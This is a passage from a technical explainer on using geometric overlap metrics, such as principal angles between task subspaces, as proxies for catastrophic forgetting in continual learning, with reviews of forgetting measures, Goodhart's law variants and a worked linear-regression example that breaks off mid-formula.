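# Geometric overlap metrics as proxies for forgetting in continual learning

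## Forgetting, geometric overlap and Goodhart's law

Continual learning is training one model on a sequence of tasks or data sources, with little or no access to the earlier data. Models trained this way tend to get worse at the earlier tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The direct way to measure forgetting is to retest the model on those tasks. Many researchers instead use a geometric overlap metric, which measures how much two tasks use the same directions in the space of the model's weights, gradients or internal features. They reason that if two tasks use different directions, learning one should not affect the other.

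Researchers measure the overlap metric as a proxy for forgetting, which is the target they care about. The proxy tracks forgetting well in some settings, but in others it never did, or it stopped doing so once a training method optimized it. We need some definitions to distinguish these cases.

### Measuring forgetting

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 32.5 percentage points to 44.1 percent. Medical questions do not contradict arithmetic, but a neural network keeps all its skills in one set of weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes, so an update that helps with medicine can disturb weights that the mathematics depended on. When the researchers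 chose the training examples by a gradient-based score, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, so the damage depends on the training method as well as on the pair of tasks.

The usual record of such losses is a table of accuracies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a table R in which the entry R(i,j) is the model's test accuracy on task j after it has finished training on task i. Here is one with invented numbers for three tasks:

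| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, condensed this table into a forgetting score. After training on task k, one takes each earlier task j and subtracts its current accuracy from the best accuracy it had at any earlier stage:

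f(j) = max over l < k of R(l,j) − R(k,j)

The forgetting score is the average of f(j) over the k − 1 earlier tasks. In the table above, accuracy has fallen from its best value by 0.30 on task 1 and 0.10 on task 2, so the score is 0.20. With two tasks, the formula reduces to R(1,1) − R(2,1), the accuracy on the old task before learning the new one minus the accuracy after. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, still lists this score among the field's four main metrics.

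Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had used a different measure, backward transfer, which compares a task's final accuracy with its accuracy right after its own training. Chaudhry and colleagues explain the change to the forgetting score with a task whose accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over training. Backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2 because it ignores the rise to 0.8 after a later task, while the forgetting score measures from that peak and gives 0.3. The two are equal in size when every task peaks right after its own training, as in the Qwen3 baseline, where backward transfer was −18.5 percent and forgetting 18.5 percent.

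The forgetting score averages over tasks and counts improvement on a task as negative forgetting, so a gain of 0.10 on one task cancels a loss of 0.10 on another. For this reason, *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) criticizes accuracy-based scores for mixing forgetting with backward transfer.

### Why researchers want a proxy

Often nobody can fill in the table. Someone who adapts a downloaded language model to a new purpose would like to know what general ability it loses, but pretraining data are often proprietary, massive and unavailable, as Cosentino (2026) points out in *PLATE*. Even with the data, retesting costs money. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the model on every task after each stage of training, which takes 400 evaluations for their sequences of 20 tasks. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) studies language models whose stored memory changes over time. Measuring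 their forgetting exactly requires a test of each past task under every intermediate state of the memory, so the paper uses an approximation that reuses a few checkpoints.

A proxy can also be available earlier than the forgetting score, which researchers can measure only after training, when the damage has happened. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a proxy that involves no geometry. A researcher trains the model for a small number of steps, measures how far accuracy drops on a fixed unrelated task, and uses that drop to predict the effect of the full run. This method still needs a test set, whereas some geometric metrics need only the weights. Geometric metrics are also smooth functions of the weights, unlike accuracy, so a researcher can add one to the training loss as an orthogonality penalty, which pushes a new task's update away from earlier ones.

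For a downloaded model, though, even the geometry is partly an estimate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, note that both the pretraining data and its gradients are unknown. They have the original model generate artificial text, tuned to expose what the new task will damage most, and compute gradients on that text. Cosentino instead looks for groups of near-identical directions among the pretrained weights and uses them as a stand-in for the features that pretraining relied on. Any error in these estimates of the old task carries over into the overlap metric.

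### Subspaces, principal angles and LoRA adapters

A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a given set of directions, such as a line or plane through the origin, or the equivalent in more dimensions. A task's subspace might contain the directions in which training on the task moved the weights, or the directions occupied by the network's activations on the task's inputs.

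Principal angles describe how two subspaces are oriented relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way among vectors orthogonal to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. An angle of 0 degrees means the subspaces share a direction, and 90 degrees means the two chosen directions are orthogonal. In practice, all the angles can be computed at once. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles.

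Much of the recent work on overlap concerns LoRA adapters, because they make a task's subspace small and easy to read off. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave a pretrained weight matrix W₀ frozen and to train only a correction, so that the layer computes with

W₀ + BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r is the rank, and it is far smaller than the dimensions of W₀. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that they adapted, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 for it holds about 197,000. On some tasks a rank of one or two sufficed. Each task's change to the layer therefore occupies at most r input directions, the rows of A, and at most r output directions, the columns of B.

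Two subspaces have several principal angles, and a metric has to reduce them to one number. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) uses the smallest angle between the gradient subspaces of two tasks. Hu and colleagues average the squared cosines, which gives a score from 0 for complete separation to 1 for complete overlap, but their aim was to compare adapters of different rank, not to predict forgetting. The choice of metric can change the result. For example, a floor and a wall are planes that share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. They overlap completely if measured by the smallest angle, score 0.5 on the average of squared cosines, and are perpendicular if measured by the largest angle.

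A low score also needs to be compared with the score expected by chance, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 12,288-dimensional space have an expected score of 8/12,288, or about 0.0007, so even an overlap of 0.01 is about fifteen times the chance level.

Overlap metrics differ further in what they compare:

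| Family | What the metric compares | What one needs to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Which units or directions respond to each task's inputs | Inputs from both tasks |
| Gradients | The directions in which each task's loss would push the weights | Old data, or stored gradients |
| Weight updates | The changes that training made, such as two LoRA adapters | The saved updates |
| Features | How the network represents inputs, by subspace or by a similarity score such as CKA (centered kernel alignment) | Inputs to run through the network |

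The families are related. In a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W, the gradient for one example is the outer product of an error signal from the output side and h. Each row of the gradient is therefore a multiple of h, so a subspace that contains the inputs also contains the rows of every gradient. A metric computed only from inputs misses the error signal. Methods also differ in which family they constrain. Wang and colleagues contrast O-LoRA, which works on adapter weights, with InfLoRA, which works on hidden features, and argue that both may represent the course of optimisation less well than gradients do.

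### Why overlap is a plausible proxy

The argument for using overlap as a proxy for forgetting is exact in one case. Suppose training on the new task adds a matrix D to a layer's weights W, and Dh = 0 for every input h the layer receives from the old task. Then (W + D)h = Wh, so the layer's output on old inputs does not change. Cosentino proves that if this holds at every layer, forgetting on the old task is zero, however large D is.

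The condition, however, applies to the old task's inputs, not its adapter. If the old adapter is B₁A₁ and the new one is B₂A₂, the new adapter changes the layer's output on an old input h by B₂A₂h, which does not contain A₁. Making the rows of A₂ perpendicular to those of A₁ therefore protects the old task only to the extent that the old inputs lie in the span of A₁'s rows.

Exact orthogonality is rare, so most arguments rest on an approximation. Let L be the loss on the old task, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse, and let D now stand for the change in all the weights together. For a small D,

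L(after) − L(before) ≈ g·D + ½ DᵀHD

The vector g is the gradient of the old loss, its slope with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of the old loss's second derivatives, and DᵀHD measures how sharply that loss curves along D.

The first term equals the length of g times the length of D times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they are perpendicular. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato built a training method on this term. They store some examples from each old task, compute the old tasks' gradients on them, and compare these with the gradient for the new task. If a step would raise an old loss, they replace it with the nearest step that would not. On a sequence of rotated handwritten digits, with one pass over the data, their method reached an average accuracy of 0.86 with backward transfer of +0.05, against 0.53 and −0.08 for ordinary training. The direction of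 an update was clearly related to forgetting in that experiment. The method assumes that the stored examples are representative and that steps are small enough for the loss to be approximately linear.

Over a whole training run the first term is often the less important one. Training on the old task stops near a minimum of its loss, where the slope is close to zero. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) therefore drops g·D and bounds forgetting by the curvature of the old loss and the distance the weights travel. Direction still counts in what remains. One can split H into perpendicular directions vᵢ, its eigenvectors, each with a curvature λᵢ, and the second term becomes

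½ Σ λᵢ (vᵢ·D)²

An update that avoids the sharply curved directions of the old task's loss increases that loss only slightly. If the subspace that a metric assigns to the old task contains those directions, forgetting should be low when overlap is low.

Experiments suggest that forgetting depends heavily on the direction of an update. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pairs of tasks by plain gradient descent and compared the new task's update with the curvature of the old task's loss. Nearly 10 percent of the update lay along the top 0.06 percent of high-curvature directions. Random changes to the weights showed no such alignment and caused negligible forgetting. The alignment appeared even when the tasks were as unrelated as classifying images and judging the sentiment of text.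 Peng and colleagues attribute it to training on the old task, which leaves weight matrices of low effective rank that channel later updates into the same few directions.

### What an angle leaves out

The same work shows how much else enters. Near a minimum of the old loss, Peng and colleagues write forgetting as a product:

forgetting ≈ ½ × alignment × (length of D)² × average curvature

Alignment is the curvature along D divided by the average curvature over all directions. An overlap metric gives at best imperfect information about this factor, because principal angles treat every direction in a subspace equally, while alignment weights each direction by its curvature. Principal angles do not depend on the length of the update or the average curvature.

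Ranking updates by angle can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the old loss has curvature 10 along one direction and none along any other. An update of length 0.1 that points exactly along the curved direction has an angle of 0 degrees and raises the old loss by ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05. An update of length 10 at an angle of 85 degrees has a component of about 0.87 along the curved direction and raises the old loss by about 3.8. The second update raises the old loss 76 times as much, even though its angle ranks it as much safer. If the curvature were 0.1 instead of 10, both increases would be a hundred times smaller, but the angles would be the same.

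Angles between subspaces also do not depend on the sign of an update, because D and −D span the same line. The sign matters when the old task's loss still has a nonzero slope. With a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10 along the shared direction, a step of 0.1 uphill raises the old loss by 0.15, while the same step downhill lowers it by 0.05. The overlap is total in both cases, even though the uphill step causes forgetting and the downhill step produces helpful transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoid this problem by testing the sign of the inner product between gradients.

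Cosentino's analysis shows why these omissions stop mattering only when overlap is exactly zero. If a family of permitted updates is nearly orthogonal to the old task, the largest change a unit step within it can make to the model's outputs on old inputs is a small amount ε, to first order. Under an assumption that ties the loss's curvature to those output changes, some update of length ρ in the family raises the old loss by at least a constant times ρ²ε², up to higher-order terms. This bound concerns the worst update in the family, which ordinary training may never find. But because the bound depends on the product ρε, a method that halves ε and doubles ρ gains nothing in the worst case.

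The formula can mispredict the forgetting score for two further reasons. First, it is a local expansion, and a long training run can move the weights too far for it to remain accurate. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, it captured the rise in old-task loss best at the start of training on the new task. Second, it describes loss, while the score counts correct answers. *The Gentle Collapse (2026)* points out that accuracy changes only at the decision boundary. For example, if the model's probability for the right answer to a two-choice question falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that question rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the answer stays correct. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 barely changes the loss but makes the answer wrong. An overlap metric could therefore predict the change in loss perfectly and still mispredict the forgetting score.

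### Goodhart's law and its four variants

So far, overlap has only been used to observe forgetting. Choosing the model with the lowest overlap, or training for low overlap directly, can weaken the relationship between the two. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which became known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this happens.

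The regressional variant of Goodhart's law can arise from noise alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for errors that raise it. Of twenty trained models, the one with the lowest measured overlap probably owes part of its rank to chance and will forget more than its overlap suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild because the chosen model is still better, on average, than one picked at random.

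In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where nobody has checked its relationship to forgetting. For example, researchers might find that forgetting falls as the angle between tasks grows from 40 to 80 degrees, and then train a model until every angle is close to 90. In that range, forgetting may depend on the length of the updates rather than the angle.

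The causal variant arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Suppose that similarity between two tasks causes both the overlap between their updates and the interference between the tasks. Forcing the updates apart then reduces the overlap but leaves the tasks just as similar, so the interference remains.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves a second party with its own aims. If reviewers judge continual-learning methods by reported overlap, a team can report the layer or adapter rank at which its overlap looks smallest.

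Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. An orthogonality penalty could produce the extremal and causal variants at the same time.

### Proxy mismatch and Goodhart failure

A proxy mismatch occurs when a proxy does not track its target in some setting, whether or not anyone optimises it. A Goodhart failure is narrower and occurs when a proxy that had tracked its target stops doing so once someone uses it for selection or optimisation. Many disappointing metrics failed before anyone optimised them, so they are not examples of Goodhart's law.

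Peng and colleagues plotted the actual rise in old-task loss alongside the estimate from the first-order term alone, the term on which arguments from gradient angles rest. The estimate captured little of the rise, and in places it predicted that the old task would improve. They had trained the networks without any measure against forgetting, so the mismatch came from using the wrong term near a minimum rather than from optimizing the proxy.

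Establishing a Goodhart failure requires showing that overlap and forgetting moved together among models that were not trained or chosen for low overlap, and that the relationship weakened or reversed among models that were. Finding a method that reaches very low overlap and still forgets is not enough, because overlap may never have predicted forgetting for those tasks and that architecture. That kind of mismatch calls for a better metric, for instance one that includes the length of the update and the curvature of the old loss. After a Goodhart failure, a better metric may also fail under the same optimisation pressure, so it is safer to keep some direct test of the old tasks out of the optimisation.

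## Measures of forgetting that disagree with one another

In 1991 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that neural networks forget because their memories share hidden units, the units between input and output. If two tasks activate the same units, training on one changes weights that the other depends on. French therefore proposed measuring forgetting by activation overlap, one of the first geometric overlap metrics. The overlap between two inputs is the smaller of their activations at each hidden unit, averaged over the units. For example, if four units respond to one input with activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0, and to another with 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, the smaller values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. The overlap is 0.225, and most of it comes from the third unit.

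If French was right, networks with more activation overlap should also forget more by other reasonable measures. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) compared activation overlap with three other measures and found that the measures often disagreed.

### The 2021 comparison of four measures

Ashley and colleagues used these definitions:

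- Retention is the network's accuracy on the first task after it has learned the second.
- Relearning compares how long the network took to master the first task originally with how long it takes to master it again after the second task. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this measure in his memory experiments of 1885.
- Activation overlap is the average over hidden units of gᵢ(a) × gᵢ(b), where gᵢ(a) is the activation of unit i on input a. This product replaces French's minimum.
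- Pairwise interference is the change in the network's error on input a after one training step on input b. A positive value means that learning b made a worse.

Measuring retention and relearning requires separate tasks and a point at which each task counts as learned. Researchers can track activation overlap and pairwise interference at every training step, even within a single task, by averaging over many pairs of inputs.

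The experiments compared four optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps against the current gradient. SGD with momentum also carries over part of its earlier steps, RMSProp divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Adam combines momentum with this scaling.

All the networks were small, with one or two hidden layers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network learned ones and twos, then threes and fours, and then repeated both tasks. It moved on whenever its running accuracy had stayed at 90 percent for five steps. The experiment on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, used the same design. In two simulated control problems, Mountain Car and Acrobot, the network learned to predict how many steps remained in an episode. The control problems have no separate tasks, so only activation overlap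 and pairwise interference apply to them. Each result is an average over 500 runs.

On MNIST the optimisers ranked as follows, with 1 for the least forgetting and an equals sign for a tie:

| Measure | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 2 | =3 | 1 | =3 |
| Relearning | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | =1 | =1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pairwise interference | 1 | =3 | 2 | =3 |

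RMSProp retained the most but had the second-highest activation overlap. SGD with momentum tied for the lowest overlap and the worst retention. Pairwise interference matched retention and relearning more closely. The measures also conflicted in the control problems. In Acrobot, SGD with momentum had the highest overlap but the least interference. Ashley and colleagues concluded that activation overlap alone cannot explain forgetting and advised against using it as the only measure.

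This is a proxy mismatch and not a Goodhart failure, because nobody had trained the networks for low overlap. But it does not fully refute French. The MNIST overlap score averages over all pairs among 40 images, ten of each digit, and nearly half of those pairs come from the same task. Two images of the same digit should activate the same units, so a high average does not necessarily mean that the two tasks overlap. The score also depends on the size of the activations, because it multiplies them together. If all of a network's activations double, its overlap quadruples, although the same units respond in the same proportions.

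On Fashion MNIST, retention was below 0.1 percent for every optimiser, so it could not be used to rank them. Relearning could, but the ranking depended on how fast each network had originally learned the task. RMSProp took 36 steps to learn the first task and 81 to relearn it, while SGD with momentum took 107 and 205. RMSProp relearned the task in less than half as many steps but ranked lower because it had learned it so quickly the first time. Ashley and colleagues recommend that researchers report retention and relearning together.

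### The forgetting score is also a proxy

Most later studies check overlap metrics against the forgetting score, the average drop from each earlier task's best accuracy. That score is itself a proxy for how well the model can still do the old tasks.

Suppose one learner reaches 60 percent accuracy on a task and keeps it, while another reaches 90 percent and falls to 80. The first has a forgetting score of zero and the second a score of 10 points, so the first scores better even though it gives twice as many wrong answers. The first learner's problem is intransigence, the failure to learn a new task. One way to measure intransigence is to compare a model's accuracy right after training on a task with that of a reference model that learned the task without restrictions. If the reference model reaches 92 percent, the first learner's intransigence is 32 points and the second's is 2.

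Any method that restricts updates, such as an orthogonality penalty, can lower the forgetting score by making the model intransigent, or less able to learn new tasks. A model that barely learns a new task loses little accuracy on the old ones, and its accuracy on the new task starts low, so it can't fall far during later training.

The score can also miss losses within a task. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and after further training it gets 15 of those 70 wrong but answers 15 others correctly. Its accuracy is still 70 percent and its forgetting score is zero, although it now fails more than a fifth of the questions it used to get right. Testing an overlap metric against the forgetting score would therefore count a correct prediction of these losses as an error.

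Sanati and colleagues argue for separating forgetting from correctness, because a learner can hold outdated beliefs and still perform well, or lose knowledge with no immediate drop in performance. They define forgetting as a loss of consistency in the learner's own predictions when it updates, and prove that exact Bayesian updating does not forget in this sense. This definition is useful for a general theory of learning, but people who deploy a model mostly need to know whether its answers are still right. Most recent alternatives to the forgetting score therefore still judge a model against the correct answers, but change how they record its errors.

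### Counting answers that go from right to wrong

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) measures forgetting question by question. Sample-wise forgetting is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. The paper separately reports backward transfer, the share that went from wrong to right. In the example above, both are 15 percent.

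Many of the tests Harmon and colleagues use are multiple choice, where some answers change by luck. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. A model that gets 30 of 100 four-option questions wrong should therefore have guessed another 10 correctly. They multiply this 10 percent by the error rate after training, here 30 percent, and subtract the resulting 3 percent from the 15 percent of answers that were lost, which leaves a chance-adjusted forgetting of 12 percent.

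The study applied this measure to nearly 30 pairs of language models, each a model before and after some stage of post-training (the training that follows pretraining), on close to 100 sub-benchmarks. One pair was the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. After the adjustment for chance, the model lost 8.0 percent of its answers and gained 8.9 percent, changes that nearly cancel out in a comparison of averages. On general knowledge, however, it lost 23.4 percent and gained 5.1 percent, while on multiple-choice mathematics it lost 6.2 percent and gained 17.8 percent.

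The correction for chance may be too small because it treats a lucky guess as no more likely to turn wrong than any other answer. If the model does not know the answer after training and guesses again among four options, it will be wrong three times in four. In the example, 7.5 of the 10 lucky answers would then turn wrong, not 3, and a model whose knowledge had not changed would show 4.5 percent forgetting. If the model instead repeats its old guesses, chance causes no changes and the correction is too large. Harmon and colleagues checked their results by counting only changes that held across two runs with different random seeds. The two measures correlated strongly across sub-benchmarks, which supports their comparisons between models more than the exact percentages.

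A right-to-wrong count also cannot distinguish lost knowledge from a change in how the model answers. Models specialised in programming sometimes gave the correct answer inside code, where the scoring program could not find it. Harmon and colleagues measured much more forgetting in such models when they used a plain chat prompt than when they first showed the models a few examples of the expected format. They accept that their measure may record a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. Researchers can look for such knowledge with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's internal features, but these have their own problems.

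### The worst-k curve

Averages over benchmarks hide losses much as averages over questions do. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CFA* using Qwen3-VL, a family of models that handle both images and text. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train models of three sizes on one narrow domain at a time: navigation, medical images or puzzles. They then tested each model on ten benchmarks outside its training domain.

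Their worst-k curve starts from the relative change in score on each benchmark. For every k from 1 to 10, it gives the average change over the k benchmarks that suffered most. The value at k = 1 is the single worst change and the value at k = 10 is the usual average. The smallest model, trained on navigation with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO, had this curve:

| k | Average change over the k worst benchmarks |
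|---|---|
| 1 | −40.5% |
| 2 | −26.9% |
| 3 | −21.3% |
| 5 | −13.8% |
| 10 | +0.4% |

The average rose slightly, but accuracy on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, fell from 82.5 to 49.1 percent. This pattern was common. Among 68 runs that learned their training domain well enough to compare, 20 had an average change better than −5 percent but lost more than 20 percent on their worst benchmark.

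Different methods hurt performance on different benchmarks. Seven of the ten benchmarks showed the largest loss in at least one run, so testing on a single benchmark chosen in advance would have missed many of the losses. Kumar and colleagues instead judge each method by its own worst results.

They also guard against intransigence. A baseline method enters their main comparison only if it improves on the training domain by at least 80 percent of the median gain of the reinforcement-learning baselines. In the navigation runs, this rule excluded a version of GRPO without weight decay, a pull of the weights towards zero. That version kept 80.7 percent accuracy on CountBenchQA and looked much safer than the version in the table, but it had reached only 34.4 percent on navigation, against 70.8 percent for the other. The threshold is still crude, because it doesn't distinguish methods that learn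 far more than the minimum from those that barely meet it. Plotting accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the old ones would show both learning and forgetting.

The worst-k curve has three weaknesses. First, it covers only the benchmarks that someone chose to run. One method, which penalised changes in the model's outputs on a set of real examples, lost at most 14.1 percent on the ten original benchmarks but up to 29.9 percent on six others. Second, the curve exaggerates damage when scores are noisy, because the lowest of ten noisy changes will usually be negative even if the model has not changed. On one test of reasoning about charts, the original model scored 28.0 percent with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Third, the curve uses each benchmark's average score, so losing 15 correct answers and gaining 15 others on the same benchmark still cancel out.

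### Scores based on the output probabilities

Counting right and wrong answers does not measure how close a wrong answer was to being right. *The Gentle Collapse* proposes six scores that use the softmax output, the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its possible answers. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values mean better retention.

The paper illustrates the idea with two models that misclassify the same image. The correct class is the first of four. Model A gives the classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, while model B gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both have an accuracy of zero on this image, but the six scores separate them:

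| Score | What it measures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-label confidence | Probability of the correct class | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Confusion margin | 1 minus the gap between the top probability and that of the correct class | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label rank | Position of the correct class in the ranking | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log rank | The same, with less weight on differences far down the ranking | 0.50 | 0 |
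| Reciprocal rank | The same, with most weight on the top places | 0.33 | 0 |
| Normalized KL | KL divergence (a distance between probability distributions) from a perfect answer, capped and reversed | 0.47 | 0 |

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, split into five tasks of 20 classes each. During training, they replayed some stored images from earlier tasks. Accuracy on a class fell to exactly zero in 31 cases. In those cases, the middle half of the confusion margins ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, and the highest was 0.85. True-label confidence was much less informative, with the middle half between 0.00 and 0.01, so some of the new scores also fall to nearly zero when accuracy reaches zero.

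The researchers then used the scores to decide which old images to replay. They estimated how fast each class was getting worse over the last few epochs (passes through the training data) and adjusted its share of the replay accordingly. With a window of three epochs, final accuracy was 41.1 percent when they tracked log rank and 34.8 percent when they tracked accuracy, which moves in jumps and gives a noisy trend. The ordinary training loss worked about as well as the new scores, so the benefit seems to come from using any smooth signal. With a window of ten epochs, the loss gave the lowest forgetting of any signal on CIFAR-100, 43.7 percent, compared with 44.5 for log rank and 53.2 for uniform replay.

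In another experiment, the researchers gave more weight in training to the replayed images with the worst scores. Weighting by normalized KL produced the lowest forgetting, 51.5 percent against 53.2 percent for uniform replay. As with the two learners above, the method with the lowest forgetting did not have the highest final accuracy. It reached 35.6 percent, slightly below the 36.3 percent for uniform replay.

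A high confusion margin at zero accuracy suggests that the model has kept some information about the forgotten classes and could recover quickly. *The Gentle Collapse* did not retrain the model on those classes to test this, as a relearning measure would. True-label confidence also falls when a model becomes less sure of answers that stay correct. The rank scores don't have this problem, because they depend only on the order of the classes. All six scores need a fixed list of possible answers, so they can't be applied directly to a language model that writes free text.

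### Separating forgetting from class overlap

A model's accuracy on an old class can fall even when the model has lost nothing. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels a new image by the stored examples most similar to it. Suppose it stores pictures of cats and then pictures of dogs. Some new cat images will now be more similar to stored dogs than to stored cats, so accuracy on cats falls, although every cat picture is still in memory. Melton, Brito da Silva and Wunsch call this overshadowing in *New Metrics for Disambiguating Feature Overlap and Catastrophic Forgetting*.

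A paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence introduces an Overlap Index, which measures how much different classes overlap, either in the raw inputs or in a network's internal features. The index adapts a method for judging how well a clustering algorithm has separated its groups, and researchers can update it as new data arrive. The paper also introduces an Overshadowing and Forgetting Index, which combines the Overlap Index with the fall in accuracy on each class to estimate how much of the fall comes from overshadowing and how much from forgetting.

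Melton and colleagues tested the companion measure on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network (a standard image classifier) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, each with the data either shuffled or presented one class at a time. The nearest-neighbour classifier is a good control because it keeps all its examples and so cannot forget, and the measure showed no forgetting for it. When its accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 with the classes in order, the measure counted the drop as overshadowing. For the convolutional network with the classes in order, measured forgetting rose with each new class, with brief spikes of overshadowing.

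This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Replaying old examples can help a network that has forgotten a class, but a nearest-neighbour classifier already has all the old examples and needs features that separate the classes better. The evidence is thin, though. The paper is a three-page abstract that presents its results as curves and gives no formula for either index. Its control shows that the index can be zero when there is no forgetting, but not that it correctly divides a drop in performance between the two causes when both are present.

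Forgetting is hardest to separate from overshadowing in a network's internal features, because later training can change them. If training on dogs moves the features of cats into the region that dogs occupy, the classes overlap because of forgetting. An index that attributes errors to overlap would then record forgetting as overshadowing. Raw inputs do not change during training, but overlap between pixels is a poor predictor of which classes a network will confuse.

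## Two linear regression tasks in which overlap and forgetting can be computed exactly

In a linear model with one training example per task, we can use algebra to calculate both the overlap between two tasks and the forgetting, and so compare them without measurement error. The same overlap can occur with no forgetting or a great deal, depending on the labels.

### Learning one example after another

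The model has a weight vector w and predicts w·x for an input x. Task 1 has a single input x₁ with label y₁, and task 2 has a single input x₂ with label y₂. Both inputs have length 1, and the angle between them is θ, so x₁·x₂ = cos θ. Each task's subspace is a line, so θ is the only principal angle between the two subspaces. The weights start at zero. On each task, training makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the label exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches the same solution.

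To fit task 1, the model moves along x₁:

w₁ = y₁x₁

It now predicts y₁ cos θ on x₂, so it is off by y₂ − y₁ cos θ. The smallest correction is a step of that size along x₂:

w₂ = y₁x₁ + (y₂ − y₁ cos θ) x₂

This step also changes the prediction on x₁, by cos θ · (y₂ − y₁ cos θ). The error on task 1 was zero before task 2, so its squared error afterwards is the forgetting:

F = cos²θ · (y₂ − y₁ cos θ)²

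Forgetting therefore depends on both the size of the correction, y₂ − y₁ cos θ, and the share of it that carries over to x₁, cos θ, but an overlap metric measures only the share.

The table gives F for y₁ = 1. The last column averages the other two, as if y₂ were equally likely to be 1 or −1.

| Angle θ | Same label (y₂ = 1) | Opposite label (y₂ = −1) | Random label (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 4 | 2 |
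| 30° | 0.013 | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| 60° | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the two inputs have the same label, forgetting peaks at an angle of 60 degrees. At smaller angles, more of the correction carries over to x₁, but the correction is smaller because after task 1 the model already predicts nearly the right answer for x₂. With opposite labels, the correction grows as the inputs become more alike, so forgetting rises steadily with overlap. Narrowing the angle from 60 to 30 degrees cuts forgetting by a factor of 4.6 if the labels are the same and raises it by the same factor if they are opposite.

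Overlap would thus rank pairs of tasks with opposite labels perfectly by forgetting, but it would exactly reverse the ranking of pairs with the same label and an angle below 60 degrees. This reversal is a proxy mismatch, since nothing in the example optimises the angle.

### Tasks with many inputs

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyse the same training procedure for tasks with many inputs. They assume that the model has more weights than any one task can determine, and that a single weight vector of length at most 1 fits all the tasks. For two tasks learned once each, they prove that forgetting is zero for every choice of labels if and only if every principal angle between the tasks' input subspaces is 0 or 90 degrees.

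The 90-degree case is the usual argument for low overlap. Shared directions are also harmless when one weight vector fits both tasks, because the tasks then cannot disagree on them. The value F = 4 in the table does not contradict the theorem, because x₁ and x₂ are the same input there with labels 1 and −1, and no weight vector can fit both.

Evron and colleagues also calculate the worst forgetting that any permitted labels can cause. With a single angle θ between the tasks and inputs of length 1, the squared error on task 1 can reach at most

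cos²θ · (1 − cos²θ)

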